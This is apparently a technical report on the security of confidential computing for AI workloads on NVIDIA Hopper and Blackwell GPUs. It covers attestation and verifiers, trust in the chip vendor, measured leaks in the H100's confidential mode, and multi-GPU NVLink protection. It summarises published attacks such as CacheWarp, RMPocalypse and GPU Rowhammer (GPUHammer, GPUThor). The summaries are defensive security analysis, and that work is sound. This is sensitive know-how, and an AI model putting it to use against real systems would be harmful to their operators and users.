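Edgeless Systems uses a similar arrangement in Continuum, its confidential AI service. Continuum resets each GPU, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and makes the GPU available only after the evidence passes. Only machines that pass attestation get the secrets that decrypt customers' requests.

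CENSUS compared a key broker with a second method, in which the VM generates the key itself and a virtual security chip seals it to the VM's measurements. The same VM can recover the key later if its software has not changed. This works without a network connection, but nobody outside the VM can revoke the key. A broker can cut off access by refusing the next request, but the VM cannot start work while the broker is offline.

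The broker seems the better choice for weights in someone else's data centre, but it cannot take back a key that a running VM already has. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. If NVIDIA revokes a firmware version after that, a running VM can keep using the weights unless the owner requires repeated checks.

### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA offers an open-source verifier that runs inside the confidential VM and a remote service that does the same job. Intel Trust Authority combines the CPU and GPU checks into one result. The options differ in which parties the user must trust.

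| Where the check runs | Who checks the GPU evidence | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier | NVIDIA's open-source code inside the VM | Whoever built the VM image, and NVIDIA for reference values and revocation data |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA for the data and for the verdict |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, after Intel forwards the evidence | Intel for the CPU verdict, and NVIDIA for the GPU data and verdict |

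NVIDIA's *Integration Options* gives the remote service the highest security rating. One advantage of the service is its current revocation data, whereas NVIDIA warns that a local check may use stale data. But a user of the remote service receives a signed verdict and cannot watch the comparison behind it. With the local verifier, a user can read the verifier's code and use the CPU's quote to confirm that the VM is running that code.

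Intel, which can also use a local GPU verifier, explains that this verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's comparison rates the network dependency of local verification as medium, which is more accurate than the "zero network dependencies after setup" it lists among the benefits. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of NVIDIA's data on the customer's premises.

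Intel's verification service checks the CPU quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. Intel calls the two services "independent verifiers", but only NVIDIA's checks the GPU. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result at all.

CENSUS adds that users should compare Intel's result with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting an online service instead of the hardware. This check is useful in practice, as CENSUS found a bug during its tests and reported it to Intel.

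Verifiers from outside the chip companies exist, but their GPU support has been incomplete. *EnclaveX*, a research system for confidential AI, used the open-source verifier Trustee. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that Trustee could not fully check the measurements from an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100.

### What a valid report leaves open

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (Kocaoğullar, Marjanov and colleagues, 2024) stresses that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. If a hospital verifies its inference server but a bug in the server mixes up two users' conversations, every hash is still correct, because the server is running exactly the program the hospital expected. A model trained on patient records might also repeat one of them in an answer to the wrong person, and encrypting the connection would not prevent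 that.

A software vendor can also publish the reference value of a deliberately malicious program, according to slides from FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference. The user would then learn only that the program is authentic. Reproducible builds partly address this problem. They let anyone compile the published source code and get the same file, bit for bit, so outsiders can connect the hash in a report with code they have read.

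The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration. It does not identify the AI model or the CUDA programs, which reach the GPU later. A user who wants to know which model produced an answer also needs measured software in the VM to hash the weights.

### How much rests on the chip maker

NVIDIA creates the GPU's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values that count as correct and decides what to revoke. If the company signed malicious firmware and published matching reference values, every check described above would pass. It could also stop customers from using their GPUs confidentially by revoking the certificates.

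Someone who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency to do this and add the fake TEE to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. The fake TEE would not necessarily let them decrypt data in a TEE that was already running, but new users might send their secrets to it.

CPU makers have similar power. CENSUS found that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel could sign an altered quote that would pass verification, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. NVIDIA says it retains the public half of each GPU's identity key, but a customer cannot check whether a copy of the private half remains.

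*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential safety testing, accepts that users have to trust the CPU vendor for its closed low-level code. It argues that this trust is limited because the processor's signing key depends on its firmware versions, so a machine cannot misreport them, and because every customer gets the same code, so an operator cannot alter it to target one victim. The argument is convincing about the operator but less convincing about the vendor, or a government that compels the vendor, because the vendor can sign a special version for one machine.

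Customers also have little code to inspect beyond NVIDIA's kernel drivers and its nvTrust attestation tools. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. This outside testing is useful evidence about the cryptography, but it does not let a customer match the firmware to source code.

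### Opening the firmware

The most direct remedy is to publish the firmware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites national cybersecurity agencies, among others, as considering open-source firmware for confidential VMs a prerequisite for independent verification. CPU makers have partly done this. Kocaoğullar and colleagues list AMD's SEV firmware, Intel's TDX modules and Arm's Trusted Firmware as open source.

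Published source code does not always let a user verify a measurement. In its 2025 tests, CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX quotes and got the same hash as Intel's official version. It found no official way to do this for the TDX module, so it had to accept that module's measurement on trust. Google provided tools to check the VM's initial firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code.

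For GPUs, the nearest equivalent is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and storage devices. The project covers both the circuit design and the firmware, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as its founding companies. CHIPS Alliance announced version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025. NVIDIA's participation does not mean that its GPUs contain Caliptra, and even with an open root of trust, the GPU's much larger resource manager would remain closed.

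Companies that won't publish their firmware can have an outsider review it. OCP S.A.F.E., a programme of the Open Compute Project, sets out a common method for these reviews. NCC Group, a security company, tells vendors that the reviews have no pass or fail result. A review only assures customers that an outsider examined the firmware in a standard way, so they still have to read the findings.

At the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit, Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD proposed a way for data-centre operators and their tenants to issue their own identity certificates to devices over SPDM. The CHIPS Alliance programme describes these certificates as independent of the identities that vendors issue. Users would depend less on the vendor's certificate authority but would still have to trust the vendor's firmware.

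### Independent reference values and public logs

Other proposals would produce reference values without relying on the developer's word. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named proposal for safety testing, uses two programs running in TEEs. One builds the developer's secret code and produces the reference values, while the other checks whether the code has the properties the developer claims. The user gets both results without seeing the code. The user still has to trust the chip vendor's certificates, so the design is more useful for closed software running in a TEE than for the TEE's own firmware.

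*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests an approach for rival states that do not trust the chip designer's reference values. They could jointly emulate a correct boot inside a confidential computing system and record the measurements, but both would then have to trust the chip that runs the emulation. The forum user with the altered driver asked NVIDIA whether outsiders could reproduce its reference values without querying a GPU, and the reply did not address the question.

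Transparency logs make vendor misconduct visible. The vendor records the hash of every firmware release in a public log that only allows additions, and verifiers reject any firmware that is not in the log. A vendor could still sign a malicious version for one customer, but it would have to leave a public record for others to find.

This works only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest log operator could show the targeted customer a special entry and hide it from everyone else. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that catching this requires either readers who compare their copies of the log or independent witnesses. Every relevant event must also go into the log that users inspect.

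Anyone can request a list of the files available from NVIDIA's reference-value service, according to an IETF wiki page, so outsiders could save copies and watch for changes. But the list does not prove that NVIDIA gives every customer the same files, and the standard verification procedure that Gu and colleagues traced does not include checking a transparency log.

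## How has the single-GPU design held up under outside analysis?

The most detailed outside study of the H100's confidential mode found leaks around the encrypted data but did not recover any user data. Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University presented it at the MLSys conference in 2026. Attacks on the CPU have been more damaging. Several have broken into confidential VMs, which the GPU's protection depends on.

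### Watching the traffic from both ends

The team's server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. It did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned a single GPU to a confidential VM. They tested two such VMs, one with NVIDIA driver version 550 and one with version 570.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can watch the GPU's firmware run, so the researchers studied what passed between it and the VM. Inside the VM, they added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and gave CUDA a modified encryption library. From the hypervisor, they dumped the shared memory to see what a hostile host would see. They also extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit and used them to label the commands in their logs. They could label the commands only because they had access to the VM, where the commands are still plaintext, while a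 host sees them as ciphertext.

The register scan was also part of this study, and the team called on NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 still-readable locations do and why the host needs them.

### Six routes between the VM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data and commands travel between the VM and the GPU. They assessed the secrecy and integrity of each route, labeling potential weaknesses "low risk" and giving confirmed violations a separate mark.

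| Route | What it carries | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests, and the replies | Confirmed leak: queue headers and addresses are plaintext | Low risk: the host can change the queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small reads and writes by the driver | Low risk: timing hints at the size | No problem found |
| Memory-fault reports | Errors caused by GPU programs | Low risk: a pointer shows when a new fault arrives | No problem found |
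| Unified virtual memory | Page moves and page-table updates | Confirmed leak: SEC2's queue and completion signals are plaintext | Low risk: the host can change that queue |
| Memory wiping | Commands to clear freed memory | Confirmed leak: the commands are readable | Low risk: the host can change the completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, programs and results | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues attribute the unevenness to NVIDIA adding protection to software that predates confidential mode, which it did so that existing programs could run unchanged. Each route has its own data format and needs its own fixes.

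### What the host can see

The driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues in shared memory. Each message has an encrypted body and a plaintext header, which includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the message fills. Plaintext pointers show which message comes next, and a plaintext table lists the address of every slot. The researchers demonstrated this leak by finding the table in a dump of the host's memory and using it to read the headers.

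A host can therefore follow the driver's activity message by message. Gu and colleagues think the host could infer the type of command with high accuracy when a message fills more than one slot, though they give no figure. These commands manage the GPU and do not contain prompts, but their timing and type could hint at what the customer is running.

Attackers once had much more to work with than this kind of metadata. Before confidential GPUs, researchers reconstructed entire neural networks by snooping on the memory and PCIe buses. Encryption now hides most of the information they used, and Gu and colleagues did not try to reconstruct a model from what is still visible.

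They did find that the duration of a transfer reveals something about its size. They timed all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of it went into sending the request, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. The team measured these times with its own logging and inferred that a host could estimate them by watching the command queues. NVIDIA could prevent this by making every request take the same time or by adding random delays. The leak is probably minor, since weights and prompts normally travel through the copy engines, not the GSP.

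The fault reports leak even less. The researchers wrote a CUDA program to cause memory errors and found that the GSP encrypted each report before putting it in shared memory, so the host can see only that a new report has arrived.

### What the host might be able to change

The host can also write to the shared memory. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that uses this access, but they argue that a host that cannot read or alter the commands could still make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder them by changing the queue pointers. An unaltered command can do harm if it runs at the wrong time, for instance if a program uses memory before the GPU has finished preparing it.

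This attack might fail in practice. If the GSP keeps its own message count, as in the example of message 41, a repeated or misplaced command fails its tag check. The host then only stops the program, which it could do anyway.

SEC2's queue raises a similar concern. A host could redirect SEC2 to a buffer of commands the host has chosen, but SEC2 checks command signatures and should reject forged ones. The completion signals are harder to defend because SEC2 cannot encrypt, which leaves the driver with no cryptographic way to tell a genuine signal from a false one.

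If the host forged the signal that SEC2 has finished wiping some memory, the driver might reuse that memory while it still held old data, which could expose one program's data to another in the same VM. The forged signal alone would not give the host the data, because the firewall would still keep the host out and the firmware wipes everything at the next reset. Gu and colleagues did not carry out this attack. They recommend protecting the queue metadata and the signals as well as the contents.

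### Why CUDA got no verdict

The one route that the team could not judge carries the most valuable data, which is the weights, prompts and results. CUDA moves this data almost entirely within its own closed-source code, so the modified kernel drivers captured little more than CUDA's setup, key requests and cleanup.

The modified encryption library showed which keys CUDA obtained, but not whether CUDA encrypts everything it should. Besides the user's data, CUDA has to protect the program code, the arguments for each program, the settings for launching it and the queues of commands. Gu and colleagues describe how CUDA could protect each of these, but label their description as speculation. Their "unknown" is therefore not evidence that the route is either flawed or safe.

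### NVIDIA's response

The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither the paper nor the conference slides by Gu and colleagues mention a reply or a fix. The paper does record one improvement. Older drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key they also used for other SEC2 work, while newer drivers have separate keys for wiping.

Later drivers have kept the same basic design. Hopper and Blackwell still send encrypted data through bounce buffers under driver 590, according to the NVIDIA release notes that Gu and colleagues cite. NVIDIA may have repaired individual routes since the tests, but customers cannot assume it has.

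### Breaking into the confidential VM

An attacker who takes over the confidential VM doesn't need any of these leaks, because the VM holds the plaintext and the session keys. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists the H100's dependence on TDX or SEV-SNP as a structural limitation. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and four studies of flaws in TDX, all published since 2022. These studies examined the CPU's protections and did not test a GPU in confidential mode.

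Some of the attacks abuse interrupts, the signals a hypervisor sends to tell a VM that something needs attention. In the Heckler and WeSee attacks of 2024, a malicious hypervisor sent signals that the VM's software handled wrongly. Heckler bypassed login checks, and WeSee could read and change the memory of the VM's operating system. Linux developers patched the kernel, so customers have to update their VM images to get the fix.

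Other attacks undermine AMD's memory protection. CacheWarp made the CPU discard a VM's recent writes, so the VM continued with old values. Its discoverers used this to log in without a password and gain administrator rights. AMD released an update to the microcode, the CPU's internal control code, for its third-generation EPYC processors. RMPocalypse, from 2025, exploited a gap during start-up when the host could still alter the table that records who owns each page of memory. The attacker could then inject code into a VM or forge its attestation, which might cause a key broker to release a model's weights. AMD issued firmware updates for RMPocalypse.

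Other attacks infer secrets from how a VM runs. The host can interrupt a VM after nearly every instruction, which is called single-stepping, or read counters that record the CPU's activity. TDXdown got around Intel's defence against single-stepping in 2024, and Intel fixed the defence in an update to its TDX module. TDXploit introduced new single-stepping techniques in 2025. In 2026, TELESCOPE attacked by reading the performance counters of a neighbouring core. On AMD processors, CounterSEVeillance recovered a cryptographic key from performance counters, and Heracles tested guesses about the contents of encrypted memory.

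These inference attacks are slow, but they work best on small secrets, and each AES key that protects the GPU's traffic is only 256 bits long. However, none of the attacks targeted these keys, and modern CPUs have special AES instructions that resist this kind of leak.

Patches protect a remote user only if the verifier rejects older versions. A key broker that accepts outdated CPU firmware could send a model's weights to a machine with a publicly documented flaw.

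### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU for the first time, with eight flips across four memory banks of an RTX A6000 workstation card. Even a few flips in the right weights can badly damage an AI model's accuracy.

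Three attacks published in 2026, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupted the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPUBreach gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory and then, through bugs in NVIDIA's driver, control of the host.

NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is not enough. With ECC off, its attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the original attack. At that rate, some flips land close enough together to defeat the correction. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average.

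They also gained full control of the host with ECC on. When ECC detects an error it cannot correct, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, and the attack can finish in under one millisecond. This version needs the host's IOMMU, the circuit that limits which memory a device can reach, to be off. A rarer triple bit flip escaped detection and allowed the attack even with the IOMMU on.

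None of these attacks succeeded against a GPU in confidential mode. The vulnerable cards in *GPUThor* are Ampere models with GDDR6 memory, while the H100 uses HBM. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100 with HBM, and Lin and colleagues found none on an A30, another Ampere card with HBM. Neither team tested an H100, whose newer HBM has extra error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can still miss multiple flips.

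The RTX PRO 6000, which supports confidential mode, uses GDDR7 memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers found bit flips on most of 25 GPUs with GDDR6 but could not compromise the GDDR7 cards they tried.

Confidential mode should also make such an attack harder to use. The attacker has to run programs on the GPU, which the host cannot do while the GPU belongs to a confidential VM. A malicious program inside the VM could still try, but the compute engines are not allowed to access memory outside the protected region, which should keep the attack from reaching the host. The remaining danger is to the model itself, because bit flips that ECC missed could alter the weights unnoticed.

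Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about their results in April 2026, and the company published guidance in August. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, watching for unusual memory errors and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

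Besides flipping bits, an attacker can spy on another customer on the same GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) examined the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU and moves memory pages between them in hardware. The researchers divided the GPU into partitions for separate customers and spied on one partition from another. They could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy by observing the effects of these page movements. NVIDIA acknowledged the report. The result shows that partitions leak information, but not that the same leak exists in confidential mode.

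### What the security bulletins cover

NVIDIA's recent bulletins mostly concern ordinary software bugs. By November 2026, stack.watch, a site that compiles official vulnerability records, had counted 418 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA products that year, up from 174 in all of 2025. The count covers everything from game drivers to cluster software, so it is weak evidence about confidential mode. None of the entries listed from 13 October to 17 November mentions that mode.

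Some of these bugs still matter to confidential computing because customers install the vulnerable software in the VM themselves. One October entry describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, that could let a malicious tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) execute code. Attestation would not detect this flaw, just as it would not detect the bug in the hospital's inference server.

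A driver flaw is more worrying because the driver holds the GPU's session keys. In 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council relayed a warning about CVE-2026-24187, a Linux driver bug rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, which could let an attacker gain extra privileges and run code. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists drivers for Tesla, NVIDIA's data-centre line, as affected. NVIDIA has released fixed versions.

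Two older flaws affected the firmware of eight-GPU Hopper servers. The first let an administrator of the server's management controller take over another controller on the GPU board, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council notice. The second let a customer with access to a GPU cause a denial of service by writing to an unsupported setting. NVIDIA fixed both in firmware 1.6.0. Confidential mode already treats management controllers as hostile, so the first flaw should not expose protected memory as long as the GPU's firewall works.

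One NVIDIA advisory directly concerns confidential mode, but it describes a false alarm. Some Hopper GPUs have been repaired by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in their attestation reports. NVIDIA says drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation without any attack. Operators who often see such failures may be tempted to ignore them and could then miss a real compromise.

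## How are eight GPUs in one server joined into one protected domain?

The single-GPU firewall blocks neighbouring GPUs as well as the host, and the CUDA calls that let one GPU access another's memory return an error, according to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025). A model split across eight GPUs cannot run with these restrictions because the GPUs must exchange partial results. NVIDIA has shipped two designs that allow this exchange. On Hopper servers, the links between GPUs are trusted and unencrypted, while Blackwell servers encrypt them.

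### Why the links are a new place to attack

A partial result is a list of numbers that a GPU computes from the prompt and the weights, so someone who knows the model may be able to reconstruct much of the prompt from it. The weights can also cross the links, for instance when software loads them onto one GPU and copies them to the others.

An attacker could tap the metal traces that carry NVLink across the circuit board, take control of a switch, or try to get the wrong GPU into the group. Software also has to program the routes between GPUs, and on a shared server a false route could deliver one customer's data to another customer's GPU.

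During an all-reduce, tampering with one number on one link can also change the calculation on all eight GPUs, because the operation sums their partial results and gives every GPU the total.

### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to one confidential VM. Data moving between the VM and each GPU is still encrypted over PCIe and passes through bounce buffers, but data moving between GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted. Verma and Drean describe this arrangement as fencing off the GPUs as a group.

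The protected domain has to include the switches that connect the GPUs. The administrator puts all eight GPUs and four switches into Protected PCIe mode, and attestation covers both. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) tells customers to start Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that sets up the routes between GPUs, inside the confidential VM, so the host does not choose the routes.

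NVIDIA's status tool reports confidential mode and Protected PCIe as separate modes. For a server in Protected PCIe mode, the guide's sample output shows the confidential computing state as "OFF" and the active mode on the next line.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe cannot replace the keys for its encrypted PCIe traffic while the VM is running, and the application crashes if a copy engine runs out of IVs. A full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second, so the software presumably uses part of each IV to identify the channel and counts with the rest. A crash is safer than a repeated IV, but the customer has to shut down and relaunch the VM to get new keys.

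### Why NVIDIA left Hopper's links in plaintext

By NVIDIA's own account, NVLink and the switches would normally be outside the trust boundary. In the introduction to its Protected PCIe verifier, NVIDIA explains that the GPUs would then have to encrypt everything they send over NVLink, using their copy engines. Gu and colleagues discuss multi-GPU operation only conceptually, but the single-GPU rules suggest how such a transfer would work:

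1. A copy engine on the first GPU reads the data from the protected region, encrypts it and writes it to a staging buffer outside the region.
2. The ciphertext crosses NVLink, through a switch, to a staging buffer on the second GPU.
3. A copy engine on the second GPU checks the tag and decrypts the data into its own protected region.
4. The second GPU's compute engines can now use the data.

Without protection, a program on one GPU can read another GPU's memory directly over NVLink in the middle of a calculation. Staging replaces each such read with a copy that software has to schedule. NVIDIA acknowledges that staging adds constraints and latency, and says that Protected PCIe "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data" to avoid it. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it listed the removal of NVLink encryption among the changes and gave performance as the reason.

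A reply in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. It calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand, and gives three reasons why an attack would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach that equipment. The added equipment might also disturb the signals enough for the customer to notice slower transfers or corrupted data.

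Each H100 has 18 NVLink connections, so a tap on one link would also capture only about an eighteenth of what the GPU sends, if traffic spreads evenly across them.

These obstacles apply only to someone tapping the wires. An attacker who compromises a switch needs no decoding equipment and disturbs no signals, because the switch already receives the data as plaintext. Compromising one of the four switches would expose roughly a quarter of the traffic from every GPU. The customer has to trust that the switch's firmware is genuine and free of exploitable bugs.

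Protected PCIe therefore looks like a reasonable defence against an operator who attacks through software. But a state with sole access to the server could build or obtain an analyser, and might not care if the customer noticed some slow transfers.

### Blackwell encrypts the links

Blackwell moves the encryption into the NVLink hardware. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, its cryptographic circuits work at or near the speed of the link. Data no longer has to pass through a copy engine and a staging buffer, so a program should be able to reach another GPU's memory much as it does without protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a roughly constant overhead per byte for this encrypted traffic, and a slowdown of a few percent for well-configured inference.

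The switches are now outside the trust boundary. They forward only ciphertext, and the administrator turns on confidential mode only for the GPUs. For Blackwell, Nertney installs Fabric Manager on the host, although it can also run in the customer's VM or a separate maintenance VM. Running it on the untrusted host is acceptable only because the switches never handle readable data. A host that misroutes traffic can disrupt the work, but a GPU that receives the wrong traffic should not be able to decrypt it.

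| Who | Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Cannot set the routes, because the VM controls the switches | Can set the routes or cut the links, but handles only ciphertext |
| Someone tapping the wiring | Can read the data and, with suitable equipment, alter it | Sees ciphertext, and how much of it passes when |
| A compromised switch | Can read and alter whatever passes through it | Sees the same as a tap, and can delay or drop messages |
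| A GPU outside the VM | None exists, because the VM has all eight | Should receive only ciphertext, even over a false route |
| Software inside the VM | Has full access | Has full access |

The Blackwell column is based on the assumption that the link uses authenticated encryption, so altered data fails its tag check. Hopper's plaintext links have no such tag. Ordinary error checking catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the data can recompute any check that doesn't use a secret key.

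Blackwell clearly improves protection against physical attackers, because tapping NVLink on a Blackwell server should reveal no more than tapping PCIe. The data is still plaintext inside each GPU, though, so an attacker who compromises one of the eight can read everything that reaches it.

### What is public about the link keys

NVIDIA has published little about how Blackwell GPUs obtain the keys for these links. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that AES-GCM with 256-bit keys protects every path into and out of the GPU. But their statement also covers Hopper, where NVLink traffic is plaintext in Protected PCIe mode, so it is not firm evidence of which cipher Blackwell uses on NVLink. A forum user searched for public documentation of NVLink encryption and found none.

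In its description of the multi-GPU mode, NVIDIA does not explain how the GPUs get their keys, how often the keys change, or how many GPUs share one. The driver could generate the keys and send one to each GPU through its existing encrypted session, or the GPUs could authenticate each other and negotiate their own.

One natural arrangement gives every pair of GPUs its own key, so n GPUs need n(n − 1)/2 keys. Eight GPUs need 28. The 72 GPUs in one of NVIDIA's larger racks would need 2,556, which is about 91 times as many keys for nine times as many GPUs. If each direction had its own key, as on the PCIe link, the totals would double to 56 and 5,112.

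The keys would take little storage. Even with separate keys for each direction, a GPU in the larger system would hold 142 keys of 32 bytes, or about 4.5 kilobytes. But the link hardware would have to find the right key and message count for every message without slowing the traffic, and the system would have to set up keys for all 2,556 pairs of GPUs before work could start.

NVIDIA is not known to use pairwise keys. All the GPUs in a VM could share one key, but each sender would need its own range of IVs. A shared key would also let one compromised GPU read the traffic between all the others. Tensor parallelism limits the added exposure, because every GPU receives the combined results anyway.

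### Why a switch that cannot read cannot add

Besides forwarding data, an NVSwitch with NVLink SHARP can add up partial results itself (in-switch reduction) and send one message to many GPUs at once (multicast).

Suppose each of eight GPUs has 16 megabytes of partial results to sum with the others. With in-switch reduction, each GPU sends its data to the switches about once, and the switches return the total. Without it, the GPUs can pass the data around a ring. Each GPU divides its 16 megabytes into eight pieces of 2 megabytes. Over seven steps, the pieces move around the ring, and each GPU adds its own numbers to what it receives. Over another seven steps, the finished sums move around the ring until every GPU has them all. Each GPU has then sent 14 pieces, or 28 megabytes, and used its own cores for the additions.

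A switch that has only ciphertext cannot do this arithmetic. AES-GCM hides a number by XORing it with a random-looking mask. Take the four-bit numbers 3 and 5, with masks of 6 and 3:

3 ⊕ 6 = 5 and 5 ⊕ 3 = 6

5 + 6 = 11 and 11 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 3 = 14

The first line gives the two ciphertexts, and the second shows a switch adding them and a receiver removing both masks. The receiver gets 14 instead of 8 (3 + 5) because removing the masks with XOR doesn't undo their effect on an ordinary sum. The sum would also lack a valid tag, so the receiving GPU would reject it. Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for this job, and giving the keys to the switch would put the switch back inside the trust boundary.

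A switch can copy an encrypted message without reading it, but only GPUs that hold the key and expect that IV can use the copies. If every pair of GPUs had its own key, the sender would have to encrypt the message separately for each of its seven receivers, so the switch would have no shared ciphertext to copy. With a shared key and suitable message counts, the switch could in principle multicast ciphertext.

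Verma and Drean report that confidential mode on Blackwell disables multicast. Separate keys would explain this, but NVIDIA may instead have turned off NVLink SHARP as a whole, so this is only weak evidence that the keys are separate.

Tensor-parallel models lose the most, because they run an all-reduce after each of the two main blocks in every layer, and these all-reduces fall back to encrypted transfers between individual GPUs. Models that mainly send different data to different GPUs lose little, because that data doesn't need to be added up or broadcast. Mixture-of-experts models send data this way when they pass each token to a few specialised sub-networks on different GPUs.

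Some software also needs changes. In SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, one routine that combines several operations required multicast memory. Without multicast memory, SGLang would have fallen back to running the operations separately, which is slower, so NVIDIA patched the routine to use ordinary shared GPU memory.

Verma and Drean contrast this with Hopper, where the switch is inside the trust boundary, and offer the difference as one reason Hopper loses less speed. Hopper's security model does allow the switch to add up plaintext. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list CUDA's multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode, and according to its operations guide, they return an error there. Multicast therefore cannot explain Hopper's advantage unless a later driver has restored these functions or NVIDIA's own communication library has another way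 to use the feature.

### From announcement to working servers

Protected PCIe became generally available with driver branch 570, on servers with eight H100s or H200s. NVIDIA added instructions for several GPUs to its deployment guide in February 2025. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode took longer. The white paper describing it is from August 2025, but that month's driver release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A forum user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear in the VM, and was told that a later release would add the feature. The same user later confirmed that it worked with the 590 driver.

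| Driver | Confidential use of several GPUs |
|---|---|
| Branch 570 | Eight H100s or H200s in Protected PCIe mode |
| 580.65.06 (August 2025) | The same for Hopper, and one GPU per VM for Blackwell |
| Branch 590 | Eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, as a forum user confirmed |
| 595.71.05 (2026) | Eight B300s, as in the tests by Verma and Drean |

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA gives the limit for both the B200 and the B300 as eight GPUs.

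The server's CPU also has to support confidential VMs. Nertney lists AMD's Milan, Genoa and Turin generations and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. NVIDIA supports only tested combinations of CPU, firmware and operating system, so a server with the right chips may still need different software. For Blackwell, the April 2026 guide requires Ubuntu 25.10 on the host and Ubuntu 24.04 inside the VM.

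Protected PCIe has further restrictions. In the August 2025 release, it worked only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches. GPUs could exchange data directly over NVLink but not over PCIe, and NVIDIA supported only its own communication library, NCCL. Separate programs could not share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism, which does work in single-GPU mode. These restrictions weaken NVIDIA's promise that existing programs run unchanged, because software that spreads a model across GPUs often uses its own fast methods to move data.

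### Can several customers share one server?

On Hopper, a confidential VM can have either one GPU or all eight. The operator must put every GPU in the server into the same mode, so one customer cannot use four GPUs in Protected PCIe mode while others use the remaining four individually. Since August 2025, a server in single-GPU mode has been able to host several confidential VMs with one GPU each. In Protected PCIe mode, confidential VMs cannot share a server because one VM controls all the switches.

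Blackwell's design is better suited to sharing a server between tenants, since only ciphertext should reach another tenant's GPU or a switch. Phala, a company that offers confidential cloud computing, tried this on a B300 server. Two GPUs inside one confidential VM exchanged data at 510.4 gigabytes per second. Phala also validated the layout for a four-GPU VM and reported running isolated tenants at the same time.

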